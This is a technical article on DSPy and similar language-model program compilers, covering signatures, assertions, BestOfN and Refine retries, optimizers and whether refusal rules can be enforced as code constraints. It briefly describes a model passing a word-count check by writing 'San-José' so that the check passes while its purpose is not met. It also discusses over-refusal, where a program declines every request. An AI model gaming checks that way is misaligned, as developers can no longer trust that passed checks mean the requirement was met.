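# Constraints written as code in DSPy and other language-model program compilers, and whether they can encode refusals

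## Language-model programs, optimizers and constraints: the background

A language-model program is ordinary code that calls a language model in one or more steps and passes results between them. A program that answers questions from a document collection might ask the model for a search query, run the search, and then send the retrieved passages back to the model with the original question. Developers have mostly written the prompt, the text of each call, by hand, through trial and error. In *DSPy*, Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues (2023) compared this to setting a classifier's weights by hand, and argued that a prompt that works for one model or pipeline may well fail in another.

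DSPy is a Python framework that began at Stanford. The developer declares what each model call should do and leaves much of the prompt's wording to a search algorithm. The project's home page, *Program, don’t prompt, your LLMs*, lists Databricks, Shopify and Dropbox among its production users and reports more than 7.5 million downloads a month.

Since the program is code, the developer can also write conditions in code that an output should satisfy, such as being short or appearing in one of the retrieved passages. Such a condition is a constraint, and the code or model call that tests it is a check. One question is whether "refuse when this condition holds" could also be a constraint, enforced by the program instead of left to the model's judgment. Most published measurements of these tools concern formatting and question answering, so they provide only indirect evidence about refusals.

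### A program with one model call

Here is a small but complete DSPy program:

```python
class QA(dspy.Signature):
    """Answer the question in one word."""
    question: str = dspy.InputField()
    answer: str = dspy.OutputField()

qa = dspy.Predict(QA)
result = qa(question="What is the capital of Belgium?")
```

The class `QA` is a signature, which declares the inputs and outputs of one model call and can include an instruction. Here the instruction is the docstring, the line in triple quotes. `dspy.Predict` is a module, a reusable program part that carries out a signature. The developer can replace it with `dspy.ChainOfThought`, without changing the signature, to make the model write out its reasoning before it fills in the answer.

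When the program runs, a component called an adapter turns the signature into a prompt. DSPy's *Writing a class-based signature* shows the resulting prompt, which lists the input and output fields with their types, lays out a marked slot for each field, and ends with the docstring as the objective. The model replies in the same layout, and the adapter parses the reply so that the developer's code can read `result.answer`. The prompt may also contain demonstrations, which are input-output examples such as a question about France followed by "Paris". A new `Predict` module has no demonstrations by default.

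An optimizer can supply them. It needs some training examples and a metric, the function that scores a program's output:

```python
def metric(example, pred, trace=None):
    return pred.answer.lower() == example.answer.lower()
```

Running the optimizer is called compiling. In the simplest non-trivial method that Khattab and colleagues describe, the optimizer runs the program on the training questions and keeps the inputs and outputs of the runs that pass the metric as candidate demonstrations. In a program with several steps, this produces demonstrations for every step, even though the developer labelled only the final answers. A search can then choose among the candidates by their scores on a validation set. Other optimizers, such as GEPA, rewrite the instruction.

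Compiling usually changes only the text sent to the model and leaves the developer's code as written, including the fields, the order of the calls and any `if` statements. But Khattab and colleagues also fine-tuned the weights of a small model and combined several compiled copies of a program by majority vote, and `dspy.Flex`, a recent addition to DSPy, extends the search to code.

Two rounds of compiling raised a one-call GPT-3.5 program's accuracy from 25.2% to 61.7% on test questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Khattab and colleagues inspected the compiled prompts and found that the gain came from demonstrations that let the model reason in the answer field before giving the number. The metric accepted these answers because it extracted only the final number. This helped with maths problems, but a developer who wanted only a number in that field would have had to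 make the metric test for one. The paper's other case study, which used questions that require facts from several passages, also scored accuracy, and neither study measured refusals.

### One requirement in four places

Suppose the answer must be one word. The developer can put that requirement in any of four places, and a different component reads each.

| Place | What the developer writes | What reads it | When it takes effect |
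|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Answer the question in one word." | The model | While the model writes its reply |
| Output type | A type that accepts only text without spaces | The parser | When the reply comes back |
| Check in code | `len(pred.answer.split()) == 1` | The program | After the call, on every run |
| Metric | The same test, as part of the score | The optimizer | During compiling |

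The instruction is a request, and nothing in the program tests whether the model complied. It is also the least stable of the four. According to DSPy's *Signatures in depth*, the instruction optimizers rewrite the docstring but not the field names or field descriptions, so the words "in one word" could disappear from the compiled program if another wording scores better. A developer can avoid this by putting the request in a field description, which the model also reads, as the cheatsheet on the DSPy website does with "often between 1 and 5 words".

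A plain `str` output type accepts any text, so it doesn't constrain the content. A `Literal` type lists the permitted values, which suits a field like "low" or "high" better than an open question. A custom type written with Pydantic, a Python library for validating data, can apply a more general test. The signature only declares the type, and the adapter parses and validates the output. The prompt also mentions the type, so the model has some information about it.

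DSPy enforces input types less strictly than output types. In DSPy's own example, a program that expects one of four season names receives "fall", which is not one of them, and DSPy issues a warning rather than an error. A strict input type is therefore not enough to screen requests.

A check in code is an ordinary function whose result determines what the program does next. DSPy's *Output Refinement* uses a check for one-word answers as its running example, which splits the answer at the spaces and counts the pieces. The cheatsheet's version mistakenly tests whether `len(pred.answer)` equals 1, which counts characters, so "Brussels" fails. The module that runs the check, BestOfN, makes up to three attempts and returns the best-scoring one even if none passes. It therefore still returns "Brussels", and a developer who looked only at the result would have no reason to suspect that the check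 had rejected every attempt.

The metric can contain any of these tests. Khattab and colleagues give an example that accepts an answer only if it matches the label and occurs word for word in a retrieved passage. But a requirement that appears only in the metric is checked only during compiling. It influences which prompt the optimizer picks, but it doesn't prevent the compiled program from later giving a user a five-word answer.

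In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Separating the Task from the Model*, a conference talk about DSPy, the practitioners Rivest and Miller (2026) similarly distinguish specifications, executable constraints and evaluations. They want to keep all three when the model changes.

### Hard and soft constraints

A hard constraint is one whose final failure stops the program or withholds the output. A soft constraint is one whose failure triggers retries or lowers a score but still lets the output through. The one-word function above could serve as either, depending on the code around it, particularly what that code does once the retries have run out.

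DSPy originally had both hard and soft constraints. Assert raised an error if the retries failed, while Suggest logged the failure and let the program continue. A test in a metric is a soft constraint because it can only lower a score.

A hard constraint can block a correct answer even when the rule is trivial. If a program is asked for the capital of Costa Rica, a hard one-word constraint withholds the correct answer, San José, because it is two words. A soft constraint allows San José, but it also allows any other two-word answer, right or wrong.

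A hard constraint also guarantees no more than its check can detect. A false pass occurs when a check approves an output that breaks the constraint. Correct code for counting words leaves little room for false passes. Constraints on meaning are harder to check, since no short function can tell whether an answer is factually accurate. For these, DSPy's documentation uses a language model as the check, called a judge, which can be wrong in the same ways as any other model call. Stopping the program whenever the judge rejects an output does not prevent false passes.

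### Constraints on form and constraints on when to answer

A refusal condition is a rule that specifies which requests the program must decline. For instance, a pharmacy's assistant program might have to decline any request for a dose for a patient under twelve. Over-refusal means declining a request that the program should have answered.

The one-word test needs only the output and is the same for every question, and if one attempt fails, another has a reasonable chance of passing. A refusal condition also depends on the request, because "I can't help with that" is the right reply to some requests and the wrong reply to others.

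A little notation makes the difference plainer. Let R(x) mean that request x meets the refusal condition, and D(y) that output y declines. "Decline when the condition holds" is then the implication R(x) → D(y). A program that declines everything satisfies it perfectly. To rule out over-refusal the developer also needs D(y) → R(x), and the full constraint is

R(x) ↔ D(y).

So there are two ways to break the constraint, and two things to test. Testing D(y) may be fairly easy, especially if the program has a dedicated output field for declining. Testing R(x) tends to be harder. If the patient's age arrives as a number in its own field, one line of code can check it. If the user writes that "my daughter has just started school", something has to infer the age, probably a judge. Retries don't correct a mistake in testing R(x), because the request is the same on every attempt, so the program keeps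 testing new outputs against the wrong standard.

Constraints on form can also unintentionally work against refusals. "I can't help with that" is five words, so it fails the one-word check, and the program tries again for a one-word reply. A `Literal` type that lists four permitted answers has no value for declining unless the developer adds one. The exact-match metric gives a refusal zero unless the training example has that refusal as its label. Without such labels, an optimizer that keeps only successful runs would keep no refusals as demonstrations. These problems are easy to fix, for example by using "declined" as a permitted value in the type, the check and the training examples, but a developer thinking only about format could easily leave it out.

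### From program assertions to DSPy 3

In ordinary programming, an assertion states that a condition must be true at a given point in the code. Python's `assert` raises an error if the condition is false, which normally ends the program. In *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (2020), Kang, Raghavan and colleagues trace the idea to work by Goldstine and colleagues in 1947 and by Turing in 1949, and apply it to machine learning.

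Kang and colleagues define a model assertion as a function over a model's inputs and outputs that returns a severity score when an error seems likely. One assertion flags a car that disappears from a single video frame and then returns. Another flags a heart-rhythm classifier that flips rapidly between diagnoses, since under European guidelines a detection needs at least 30 seconds of signal. No assertion took more than 60 lines of code, and between 88% and 100% of what they flagged was a real error. This precision figure doesn't count the errors that the assertions missed, and Kang and colleagues acknowledge that assertions may not fully specify correct behavior. A failed assertion could be logged, trigger a corrective action such as shutting down an autopilot, or mark data for further training.

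A program can also tell a language model in text what was wrong with its output and ask it to try again. Matei Zaharia co-wrote both the 2020 work and the October 2023 DSPy paper, which left this kind of automatic backtracking to future work and described typed fields as still being explored. In December 2023, *DSPy Assertions* introduced "LM Assertions", a construct for stating constraints that a model's outputs should satisfy.

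Assert and Suggest lasted about a year. The modules BestOfN and Refine replaced them as of DSPy 2.6, and the release list of DSPy (2026) dates version 2.6.0 to 30 January 2025. The release notes for that version mention simplifying the built-in modules to prepare for "assertions v2", and the old documentation page now opens with a notice that assertions are deprecated and unsupported. Version 3.0.0 followed on 12 August 2025. Its release notes mostly emphasize new optimizers and list Refine among the new and updated modules.

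The latest version on the Python Package Index is DSPy 3.5.0, dated 10 November 2026 in pepy.tech's download statistics (*dspy-ai*, 2026). Version 2.5.41, which predates the change, still made up 6.4% of downloads under the package's alternative name, `dspy-ai`, over the most recent quarter. Some of those downloads come from automated builds, but programs that rely on the original assertions may well still be running.

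## What happens at run time when a check fails

DSPy has had two designs for handling failed checks. In the first, developers used Assert and Suggest to state a condition between two steps of a program. In the second, which replaced it, BestOfN and Refine wrap a whole module and score its output. Only the first design had a built-in way to stop the program when a check failed.

### Assert and Suggest

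An assertion was a line of code that followed the model call it tested. In an example on the old documentation page for *DSPy Assertions*, a model writes a search query that may have at most 100 characters. A simplified version looks like this:

```python
result = self.write_query(question=question, context=passages)
dspy.Suggest(len(result.query) <= 100,
             "Use at most 100 characters for the query.")
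```

The first argument to an assertion is the condition, which can be any Python expression that evaluates to true or false. The expression can call a model, so the condition can be a language model's judgment as well as a simple character count. The second argument is an error message that the developer writes for the model. An optional third argument names the backtrack target, which is the module to run again. By default, DSPy goes back to the last module that ran before the assertion. Naming an earlier module makes sense when a bad answer comes from a bad search, because rerunning only the module that wrote the answer would leave the same useless passages in the prompt.

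If the condition is false, a module called Retry wraps the target module and adds two fields to its prompt, one for the failed output and one for the developer's message. In a real example from the documentation, the question was about an actress who had played Ophelia and also appeared in the film *The Shore*, and the model's first query was 114 characters long. The second prompt repeated the question and the retrieved passages, with the long query under "Past Query" and the message under "Instructions". The model then shortened the query to 50 characters.

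*DSPy Assertions* defines each construct with three transition rules. Let σ be the program's state, r the number of retries the assertion has used so far, and R the maximum number of retries.

| Condition | Retries used | Assert | Suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Any number | Continue, with r back at 0 (σ′₀) | The same |
| False | r < R | Run the target module again, with r one higher (σᵣ₊₁) | The same |
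| False | r ≥ R | Raise an error with the message and stop (σ^⊥) | Log the message as a warning and continue, with r back at 0 (σ″₀) |

The documented default for R is 2, so one assertion can lead to three runs of the module, the original and two retries. The count resets to zero when the program moves on, so the next assertion gets its own two retries.

The two constructs differ only in the last row, and even that difference depended on the program's settings. Both raised a Python exception, which a wrapper around the program caught and handled according to the rules. The developer had to switch this wrapper on, and could replace its handler with one that ignored assertions or one that logged failed hard assertions instead of stopping the program. One line elsewhere in the code could therefore turn every Assert into a soft constraint.

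The paper describes Assert as the construct for critical conditions, but the documentation recommended it for catching errors early in development, much as programmers use ordinary assertions. Catching errors during development is a weaker role than guarding a finished program against outputs that its users should never see.

### How much a retry can help

Suppose that each attempt passes the check with probability p and that the attempts are independent. All N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the probability that at least one passes is

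1 − (1 − p)^N.

With p = 0.6 and three attempts, this gives 1 − 0.4³ = 0.936. A program that fails its check on four outputs in ten would end up failing on about one in sixteen. (Some of the outputs that pass may still be false passes.)

In practice the gain is usually smaller, because 0.6 is an average over inputs and some inputs are much harder than others. If the program always passes on half of its inputs and passes one time in five on the other half, the average is still 0.6. But within three attempts it passes on all of the easy inputs and 1 − 0.8³ = 48.8% of the hard ones, or 74.4% overall instead of 93.6%. A first failure makes a second more likely, because failures cluster on the hard inputs.

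The correct calculation applies the formula to each input separately and then averages the results, as *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) does for problems of varying difficulty. When difficulty varies, applying the formula to the average success rate always gives an overly optimistic estimate. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) notes that this holds even if the attempts on any one task are independent.

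In the one-word check on capital cities, a model that knows the capital of Costa Rica will fail nearly every time, because San José is two words, however well it does on Belgium and France. If p, the chance of passing on a single attempt, is zero for some input, no number of retries helps. If many inputs have a very small p, failures shrink slowly as the number of attempts, n, grows. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derives a power law, n^(−α), in place of the exponential decline that independence would suggest. With α = 0.5, each halving of the remaining failures takes four times as many attempts.

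*Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) compares the simple formula with published results for coding agents, which use a language model to fix software bugs. One of them, USEagent, solved 33.2% of its tasks on the first attempt. The formula predicts 86.7% within five attempts, but the agent solved only 49.5%, even though each attempt started afresh. Yang attributes the gap to task difficulty. Retries after a failed format check should also succeed less often than the formula predicts, but the size of the gap may differ because fixing a bug is a much longer task than writing a valid line of JSON.

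Retries that include the failed attempt in the prompt raise a further problem, since the first failure can affect the next attempt directly. Yang models this with one success rate for the first attempt, p₀, and a lower one, p₁, for every later attempt:

p₀ + (1 − p₀)[1 − (1 − p₁)^(N−1)].

Another coding agent, Verdent, solved 76.1% of its tasks on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. If the attempts were independent, it would have solved 98.6% within three. Yang's formula matches the observed figures if p₁ is 11.3%, but Yang calculated p₁ from the same 81.2%, so the match doesn't test the model. Uneven difficulty could produce the same pattern, because the tasks left after the first attempt are mostly hard ones.

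*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) provides better evidence from tests on six small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Gumaan chose a faulty tool call and compared the model's probability of writing it with and without that call and its error message in the prompt. Among four candidate calls, the probability of the faulty one rose from 0.06 to 0.54. Replacing the error message with a neutral acknowledgement barely changed this increase. Gumaan estimates that the mere presence of the failed call accounted for 83% of the effect.

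Describing the failure without quoting the failed call removed 76% of the effect, but telling the model not to repeat the call didn't help. Deleting the failure and starting again from the original prompt produced exact repeats most often, because these models always wrote their most likely output, which is the same each time for the same prompt.

DSPy's Retry module put the failed output into the prompt word for word, the arrangement that did badly in Gumaan's tests. But the copying effect got weaker as the models got larger, and DSPy programs generally use models far larger than the ones Gumaan tested. The results for DSPy's own assertions suggest that the assertion's message often had more effect than any tendency to repeat the failed output.

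### What the assertion experiments found

*DSPy Assertions* reports on four tasks built from HotPotQA, a set of questions that need facts from more than one Wikipedia article. In the first, the program searches twice and gives a short answer. The second asks for a longer answer with citations, the third for a multiple-choice quiz in JSON, and the fourth for a tweet that answers the question. The researchers ran OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo on 500 test items and compared each program with the same program without assertions. For quizzes and tweets, both versions had an instruction that listed the constraints, so the version with assertions had no advantage from knowing the rules.

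These are the test results for programs without compiled demonstrations, in percent:

| Task | Measure | No assertions | Assertions at run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop questions | Suggestions passed | 66.2 | 88.0 |
| | Correct answer | 41.6 | 43.0 |
| Long answers | Text supported by its citation | 78.8 | 90.8 |
| | Contains the answer | 60.2 | 60.4 |
| Quizzes | Valid JSON | 37.6 | 98.8 |
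| | Includes the right answer | 34.8 | 76.6 |
| Tweets | No hashtags | 19.8 | 67.6 |
| | Engaging | 32.2 | 36.4 |
| | Within the length limit | 99.6 | 96.6 |
| | Contains the answer | 46.0 | 41.0 |
| | Faithful to the passages | 79.0 | 70.4 |

The quiz result is the most impressive, and resampling alone can't easily explain it. Starting from 37.6%, three independent attempts would give about 76% valid JSON, and reaching the observed 98.8% would take ten. With a shorter instruction that didn't mention JSON, the share of valid JSON rose from 2.8% to 93.4%, which would take about 96 independent attempts. The error message probably gave the model information that was missing from the instruction.

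The results differ for search queries. If each attempt had an independent 66.2% chance of passing, three attempts would succeed about 96% of the time, but the program reached 88.0%. The comparison is rough because the program tests two conditions at each of two searches, but we would expect such a gap if some questions are hard to turn into a short and distinct query.

Passing more checks did not always improve the final output much. The multi-hop program passed its suggestions far more often, but it gave only seven more correct answers out of 500, a difference that could well be due to chance. The checks concerned the length and distinctness of the search queries, and a short query that differs from earlier ones can still find the wrong article.

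The tweet program is the most instructive example of enforcing several rules at once. It had five suggestions, one for each measure in the table, yet only two of the measures improved. The other three, including faithfulness, got worse. An overall quality score barely changed, from 30.5% without assertions to 30.6% with them.

*DSPy Assertions* attributes this to "conflicting suggestions". Each failed check makes the model rewrite the whole tweet, and a rewrite that fixes one fault can introduce another. Its examples are two tweets about the Treaty of Trianon, both from compiled versions of the program. One is plain, has no hashtag and fails the check that the tweet is engaging. The other, which uses the phrase "gripping tale", passes that check but ends with a hashtag. Suggest's three rules also don't compare attempts, so when the retries run out, the program continues with the latest tweet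 even if an earlier one was better.

The paper supports this explanation with selected examples, not with a test that removes one suggestion at a time. The explanation still fits the figures for "contains the answer" fairly well. That check is ordinary code comparing the tweet with the labelled answer, which a deployed program wouldn't have. A faulty judge therefore can't explain why the share of tweets with the answer fell by five percentage points. The share also fell on the validation set and in the runs with shorter instructions.

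A simpler problem may partly explain the fall in faithfulness from 79.0% to 70.4%. The printed program uses a judge to check whether the tweet is grounded in the context, but passes the judge "N/A" instead of the retrieved passages. If the experiment ran this code, the judge had nothing to compare the tweet with, and some retries probably replaced faithful tweets unnecessarily. No exception or warning would have revealed the broken check.

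All four programs used Suggest, so the experiments did not measure the hard form. The remaining failures suggest that if the JSON and hashtag conditions had been hard, the programs would have withheld roughly 1% of the quizzes and a third of the tweets, assuming the same number of retries and the same success rates.

None of the tasks concerned safety. Every question had an answer that the program was meant to give, so a refusal would have counted as a missing answer. The quiz result shows that a model can often repair a format when told what is wrong. It gives little reason to expect the same for a refusal condition, where the difficulty is often recognizing that a request should be refused.

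### BestOfN and Refine

In current versions of DSPy, the developer writes a reward function and passes it to a wrapper together with the module:

```python
def one_word(args, pred):
    return 1.0 if len(pred.answer.split()) == 1 else 0.0

best = dspy.BestOfN(module=qa, N=3, reward_fn=one_word, threshold=1.0)
```

The reward function receives the call's inputs and the module's output, and returns a number. It can therefore test an output against its request, which a refusal condition needs. `N` is the maximum number of attempts, and `threshold` is the score at which the wrapper stops trying. A fourth setting, `fail_count`, applies to exceptions, not low scores.

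On each attempt, DSPy copies the module, runs the copy, scores the output and keeps that output if its score is the highest so far. The loop ends as soon as a score reaches the threshold. The wrapper then returns the best output, even if its score is below the threshold. If several outputs tie for best, it returns the earliest.

To make the attempts differ, DSPy gives each one a new rollout ID, a number that prevents DSPy from reusing a stored reply to the same prompt. It also runs each attempt at a temperature of 1.0, which makes the model's choice of words more random. According to DSPy's *Built-in module variants*, this temperature overrides the developer's setting. The override applies to the first attempt too, so wrapping a module can change its answers even when nothing fails.

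Returning the best attempt is reasonable for many constraints on form. In one of DSPy's examples, the reward for a summary falls gradually as its length moves away from 75 words. A threshold of 0.9 accepts anything from 63 to 87 words, and if all 50 attempts miss that range, the closest one is probably still useful. An attempt that nearly meets a refusal condition is seldom useful. If the pharmacy program from the previous section gives a dose for a child on every attempt, the wrapper returns one of those doses.

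Combining several checks into one score needs care for the same reason. Suppose the tweet program's five checks each contribute 0.2. If no tweet passes them all, one that fails only on faithfulness scores 0.8 and beats a faithful tweet that has a hashtag and sounds dull, which scores 0.6. Unlike Suggest, BestOfN compares attempts, but it uses their total scores, so a critical condition counts for no more than the developer's weights allow.

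Refine follows the same loop and adds feedback. After each failed attempt except the last, DSPy makes an extra model call to write advice. The prompt contains the source code of the module and the reward function, the inputs and outputs of the module's steps, the score and the threshold. The advice is divided by module part, and on the next attempt each part receives its own advice in an extra input field called `hint_`.

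Refine replaces the developer's message in Suggest with a hint that a model writes from the code. This saves work, and it should be enough for the one-word check, because the rule is visible in the function. It works less well when the rule is somewhere else, because DSPy reads only the text of the reward function, not of any function or judge it calls. In the documentation's example for factual accuracy, the reward function passes the answer to a judge and returns 1 or 0, so the call that writes the hint has the judge's name and the low score, but not the judge's instruction or reasoning. A developer who wants better hints can put the rule in a comment inside the reward function.

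A hint based on the code can also lead the model to pass the check without meeting its purpose. If the hint is that splitting the answer at spaces must leave one piece, the model can pass by writing "San José" as "San-José".

The choice between the wrappers depends largely on why the attempts fail. BestOfN gives the model no new information, so it suits outputs that are right some of the time. In the quiz experiment without JSON in the instruction, three such attempts would have left more than nine in ten quizzes invalid. Refine can supply the missing requirement, but it needs extra calls. With N = 3 and a module that makes one model call, BestOfN makes up to three calls and Refine up to five. A judge in the reward function adds up to three more to either. Refine's separate advice also resembles the failure description that worked best in Gumaan's tests, although the advice can still quote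 the failed output.

DSPy's reference pages for BestOfN and Refine give no pass rates, so the figures for Assert and Suggest don't directly apply to them. An assertion could test an intermediate result and go back to a particular step, but BestOfN and Refine score only the wrapped module's output and then rerun the whole module. To check a search query before the search runs, the developer has to wrap the query-writing module on its own.

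### Putting back the hard stop

Other libraries treat running out of retries as an error. Instructor, a Python library for getting structured data from language models, has a retry exception that carries the failed attempts, the last reply and the number of tokens used. Guardrails AI, which makes a library for validating model outputs, lets the developer choose an action for each failed check and recommends exceptions for more complex programs. In DSPy the developer has to add this step, but it takes only a few lines:

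```python
def answer_or_stop(question):
    pred = best(question=question)
    if pred is None or one_word({"question": question}, pred) < 1.0:
        raise ValueError("No attempt passed the check.")
    return pred
```

The function runs the wrapper and tests the returned output again. If the output fails, the function raises an exception, so the caller has no output to pass on by mistake. A check in plain code gives the same result both times, but a judge might approve an output it rejected the first time, so it is safer to save the original score and test that.

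Raising an exception inside the reward function doesn't stop the program, because DSPy runs both the module and the reward function inside a `try` block, which catches the exception, prints a line and normally moves on to the next attempt. The exception does prevent the wrapper from returning that output, because the output never gets a score. The wrapper could still return an output that scored zero.

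What happens after repeated exceptions depends on `fail_count`, which equals N unless the developer sets it. When an attempt raises an exception, the code compares the attempt's index, counted from zero, with `fail_count`. It passes the exception on to the caller if the index is larger, and otherwise lowers `fail_count` by one. This leads to some behavior that the documentation doesn't prepare the developer for:

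- With N = 3, three exceptions in a row on a new wrapper do reach the caller, at the third attempt. With N = 1 or N = 2 they never do, and the wrapper returns `None`. This is why the function above tests for `None`.
- A comment in DSPy's guide describes `fail_count=1` as raising an error after the first failure. In the source, the first exception leads to another attempt, and only an exception on the second attempt reaches the caller.
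- Setting `fail_count=0`, the obvious way to tolerate no exceptions, has no effect. Python treats the zero as a missing value, and the code replaces it with N.
- The wrapper never resets `fail_count`. With N = 3, four calls that each recover from an exception on the first attempt bring it down to −1, and the same exception on a fifth call then goes straight to the caller.

This handling can hide a mistake in the check. If the reward function contains a misspelled field name, every attempt raises an exception, and with N = 2 the only signs are two printed lines and a result of `None`. The program does withhold the output, but a developer who assumes that `None` means the model broke the rule could spend a long time changing the prompt instead of fixing the check.

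The test also has to stay outside every wrapper. If `answer_or_stop` becomes part of a larger module that another BestOfN wraps, the outer wrapper catches the exception and starts again. Calling the function again on the same question may not help, because the rollout IDs start from the same number on each call. If DSPy has stored the earlier replies, it should return the same failed attempts. A larger N gives the model new attempts.

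## How an optimizer uses checks to choose prompts and examples

Retries at run time add model calls whenever an output fails a check, for as long as the program is in use. Compiling can reduce these extra calls if it finds a prompt that helps the model pass on the first attempt more often. A check can influence compiling by determining which runs become demonstrations, by supplying examples of failures with their repairs, or by contributing to the metric.

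### Checks as a filter on demonstrations

BootstrapFewShot, DSPy's basic optimizer for demonstrations, uses a teacher program to produce demonstrations for a student, the program that the developer wants to compile. By default the teacher and student are the same program, but DSPy also accepts a different teacher with a compatible structure. The optimizer runs the teacher on the training inputs and records each run as a trace of every step's inputs and outputs. It then takes the student's demonstrations from the traces that pass the metric.

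By default, DSPy keeps at most four of these demonstrations and tries each training input once, so they tend to come from inputs the teacher already handles well. Raising `max_rounds` gives the teacher more attempts, at a temperature of 1.0, and it may then succeed on some harder inputs.

Here is a metric that combines the one-word check with a test for the right city:

```python
def metric(example, pred, trace=None):
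    correct = example.answer.lower() in pred.answer.lower()
    one_word = len(pred.answer.split()) == 1
    if trace is None:
        return (correct + one_word) / 2
    return correct and one_word
```

BootstrapFewShot passes a trace to the metric, so the last line applies and "The capital is Brussels" doesn't become a demonstration. When DSPy only compares finished programs, it passes no trace, and the same answer earns half a point. The last line has to be strict because, according to DSPy's *BootstrapFewShot family*, a run passes if the metric returns anything that Python counts as true, unless the developer sets a threshold. Python counts 0.5 as true, so the four-word answer would pass if the metric always returned the graded score.

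DSPy's own example of such a metric follows the same pattern, averaging two tests when there is no trace and requiring both to pass when there is one.

Some demonstrations bypass the filter. After collecting the runs that passed, BootstrapFewShot fills the remaining places with labelled examples straight from the training set, up to a default limit of 16. If one of the labels is "San José", the compiled prompt can contain a two-word answer alongside demonstrations that passed the one-word check. Setting `max_labeled_demos` to zero keeps these examples out.

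In a program with several steps, a metric that tests only the final answer can also accept a trace with a bad intermediate step. The model might write a useless search query but answer correctly from memory, and the query would then be stored as a demonstration of how to search. *DSPy Assertions* reports that plain bootstrapping sometimes stored wrong intermediate outputs in this way. To prevent this, it turns on assertions in the teacher, which then retries a query that is too long and continues with the repaired one. Retrying can also let the teacher succeed on inputs it would otherwise have failed, which gives the student some harder demonstrations.

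The paper describes the resulting demonstrations as guaranteed to follow the intermediate constraints. Assert does guarantee this, because a run that keeps failing never reaches the metric. But the experiments used Suggest, which lets the run continue, so a trace with a failed suggestion could still pass a metric that checks only the answer.

Current versions of DSPy have neither construct, but the metric can do the same job. DSPy's *Metrics and evaluation* explains that the optimizer supplies the trace when the metric depends on how the program reached its answer. The metric can then reject any run with a query longer than 100 characters. A false pass at run time affects one output, but during optimization it does more harm because it can put a bad example into every later prompt.

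### Failures and repairs as demonstrations

When the teacher retries, it produces both a failed output and a repaired one. *DSPy Assertions* proposes keeping both in a "counterexample", a demonstration that shows a mistake followed by its correction. For the one-word check, the counterexample might contain "The capital is Brussels", the message "Answer in one word", and then "Brussels". This is meant to help the student avoid the mistake on its first attempt, so that the compiled program complies more often without retries.

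Counterexamples might make a model more likely to repeat the errors they show. In Gumaan's tests on small models, a failed tool call in the prompt made the model more likely to write the same call again, and a counterexample also puts a failed output into every prompt. The effect may be weaker or absent with counterexamples, because the failed output belongs to a different input and is followed by a correction. The paper's experiments with counterexamples can't settle this, because they always used the filter too.

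### Checks as part of the score

An optimizer that tries several prompts needs a score to choose among them. The assertion experiments used BootstrapFewShotWithRandomSearch, which repeats the bootstrapping with different sets of demonstrations and keeps the program that scores best on validation examples.

A check can enter the score as one term in a sum, or as a gate that sets the whole score to zero when the check fails. The paper's score for tweets uses both. Let a, l, h, e and f each equal 1 if the tweet contains the answer, keeps to the length limit, has no hashtags, is engaging, and is faithful to the passages, and 0 otherwise. The score is

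a × l × (a + l + h + e + f) / 5.

A tweet without the answer scores zero. A tweet that has the answer and is short enough scores at least 0.4, and each of the other three qualities adds 0.2. The quiz score works the same way. A quiz scores zero unless it is valid JSON and includes the right answer. If it meets both conditions, it scores at least two thirds, and plausible wrong answers can add the remaining third.

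A prompt whose tweets all fail the engagement check loses at most 0.2 per tweet, and the optimizer can still choose it if it gains more than that elsewhere in the score. The gates may also determine which runs become demonstrations. If the developer has set no threshold, the filter rejects a run that scores zero but keeps one that scores 0.4, so the checks for hashtags, engagement and faithfulness don't exclude any runs.

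Adding up the results of several checks is harder with assertions because they run one after another. *Toward Open Earth Science as Fast and Accessible as Natural Language* (2025) describes this as a practical limitation, since a failed condition must either stop the program or be ignored for the next one to run. A metric can instead run every check on the finished output and count the failures.

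MIPROv2, another widely used DSPy optimizer, bootstraps several sets of demonstrations, has a model propose several instructions, and tries combinations of the two. A Bayesian optimizer chooses which combination to try next based on the scores so far. A check can filter the demonstrations and count toward the score, but MIPROv2 does not use any written explanation of why the check failed.

The choice of metric affects how the compiled program performs. In *Is It Time To Treat Prompts As Code?*, Lemos, Alves and Ferraz (2025) compiled a program that detects faulty data-analysis code, once to maximize recall (the share of faulty snippets that it flags) and once to match the labels. With Llama 3.1-70B, recall rose from 70.6% to 85.6% when the program was compiled for recall, and to 76.0% when it was compiled to match the labels. GPT-4o-mini had flagged every faulty snippet before compiling,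 along with many good ones. Compiling for recall lowered its recall to 96.0%, while compiling to match the labels lowered it to 94.6% but raised accuracy from 64% to 82%. Recall alone is a poor target for a detector because a program can maximize it by flagging everything. Similarly, a program can satisfy a refusal condition that ignores over-refusal by declining every request.

### What compiling with checks achieved

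*DSPy Assertions* compares plain compiling with two other arrangements. In one, assertions are active only while the teacher produces demonstrations. In the other, they are also active when the compiled program runs. These are the test results for three of the four tasks, in percent:

| Task | Measure | Plain compiling | Compiling with checks | Checks at run time too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop questions | Suggestions passed | 63.4 | 71.6 | 91.6 |
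| | Correct answer | 40.4 | 46.2 | 45.4 |
| Long answers | Text supported by its citation | 79.6 | 81.2 | 91.8 |
| | Contains the answer | 56.4 | 57.4 | 55.4 |
| Quizzes | Valid JSON | 100 | 99.8 | 100 |
| | Overall score | 81.7 | 80.5 | 87.2 |

For multi-hop questions, compiling with checks cut failures from 36.6% to 28.4%. Run-time retries removed most of the remaining failures, though the uncompiled program with retries already had a pass rate of 88.0%. The program compiled with checks gave 29 more correct answers out of 500 than the one compiled without them. This is more encouraging than the seven added by retries alone, but the difference could still be partly chance.

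In the quiz task, the checks added nothing during compiling. The paper's main quiz result is a rise in the overall score from 30.5% to 87.2%, but compiling without them already raised it to 81.7%. The metric already required valid JSON, so compiling filtered for format even without the checks.

That filter worked even when valid outputs were rare. With a minimal instruction that didn't mention JSON, the uncompiled program produced valid JSON for 1.3% of the validation questions and 2.8% of the test questions. On 300 training examples, those rates would yield roughly four to eight valid quizzes, which is enough for a set of demonstrations. A run-time check, by contrast, needs a valid output for each new input. After compilation, the program produced valid JSON every time.

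The tweet results are much less stable:

| Instruction | Compiling | No hashtags | Engaging | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | Plain | 100 | 2.0 | 32.8 |
| Detailed | With checks | 95.0 | 73.0 | 42.9 |
| Minimal | Plain | 0.2 | 46.6 | 30.8 |
| Minimal | With checks | 97.4 | 2.6 | 34.3 |

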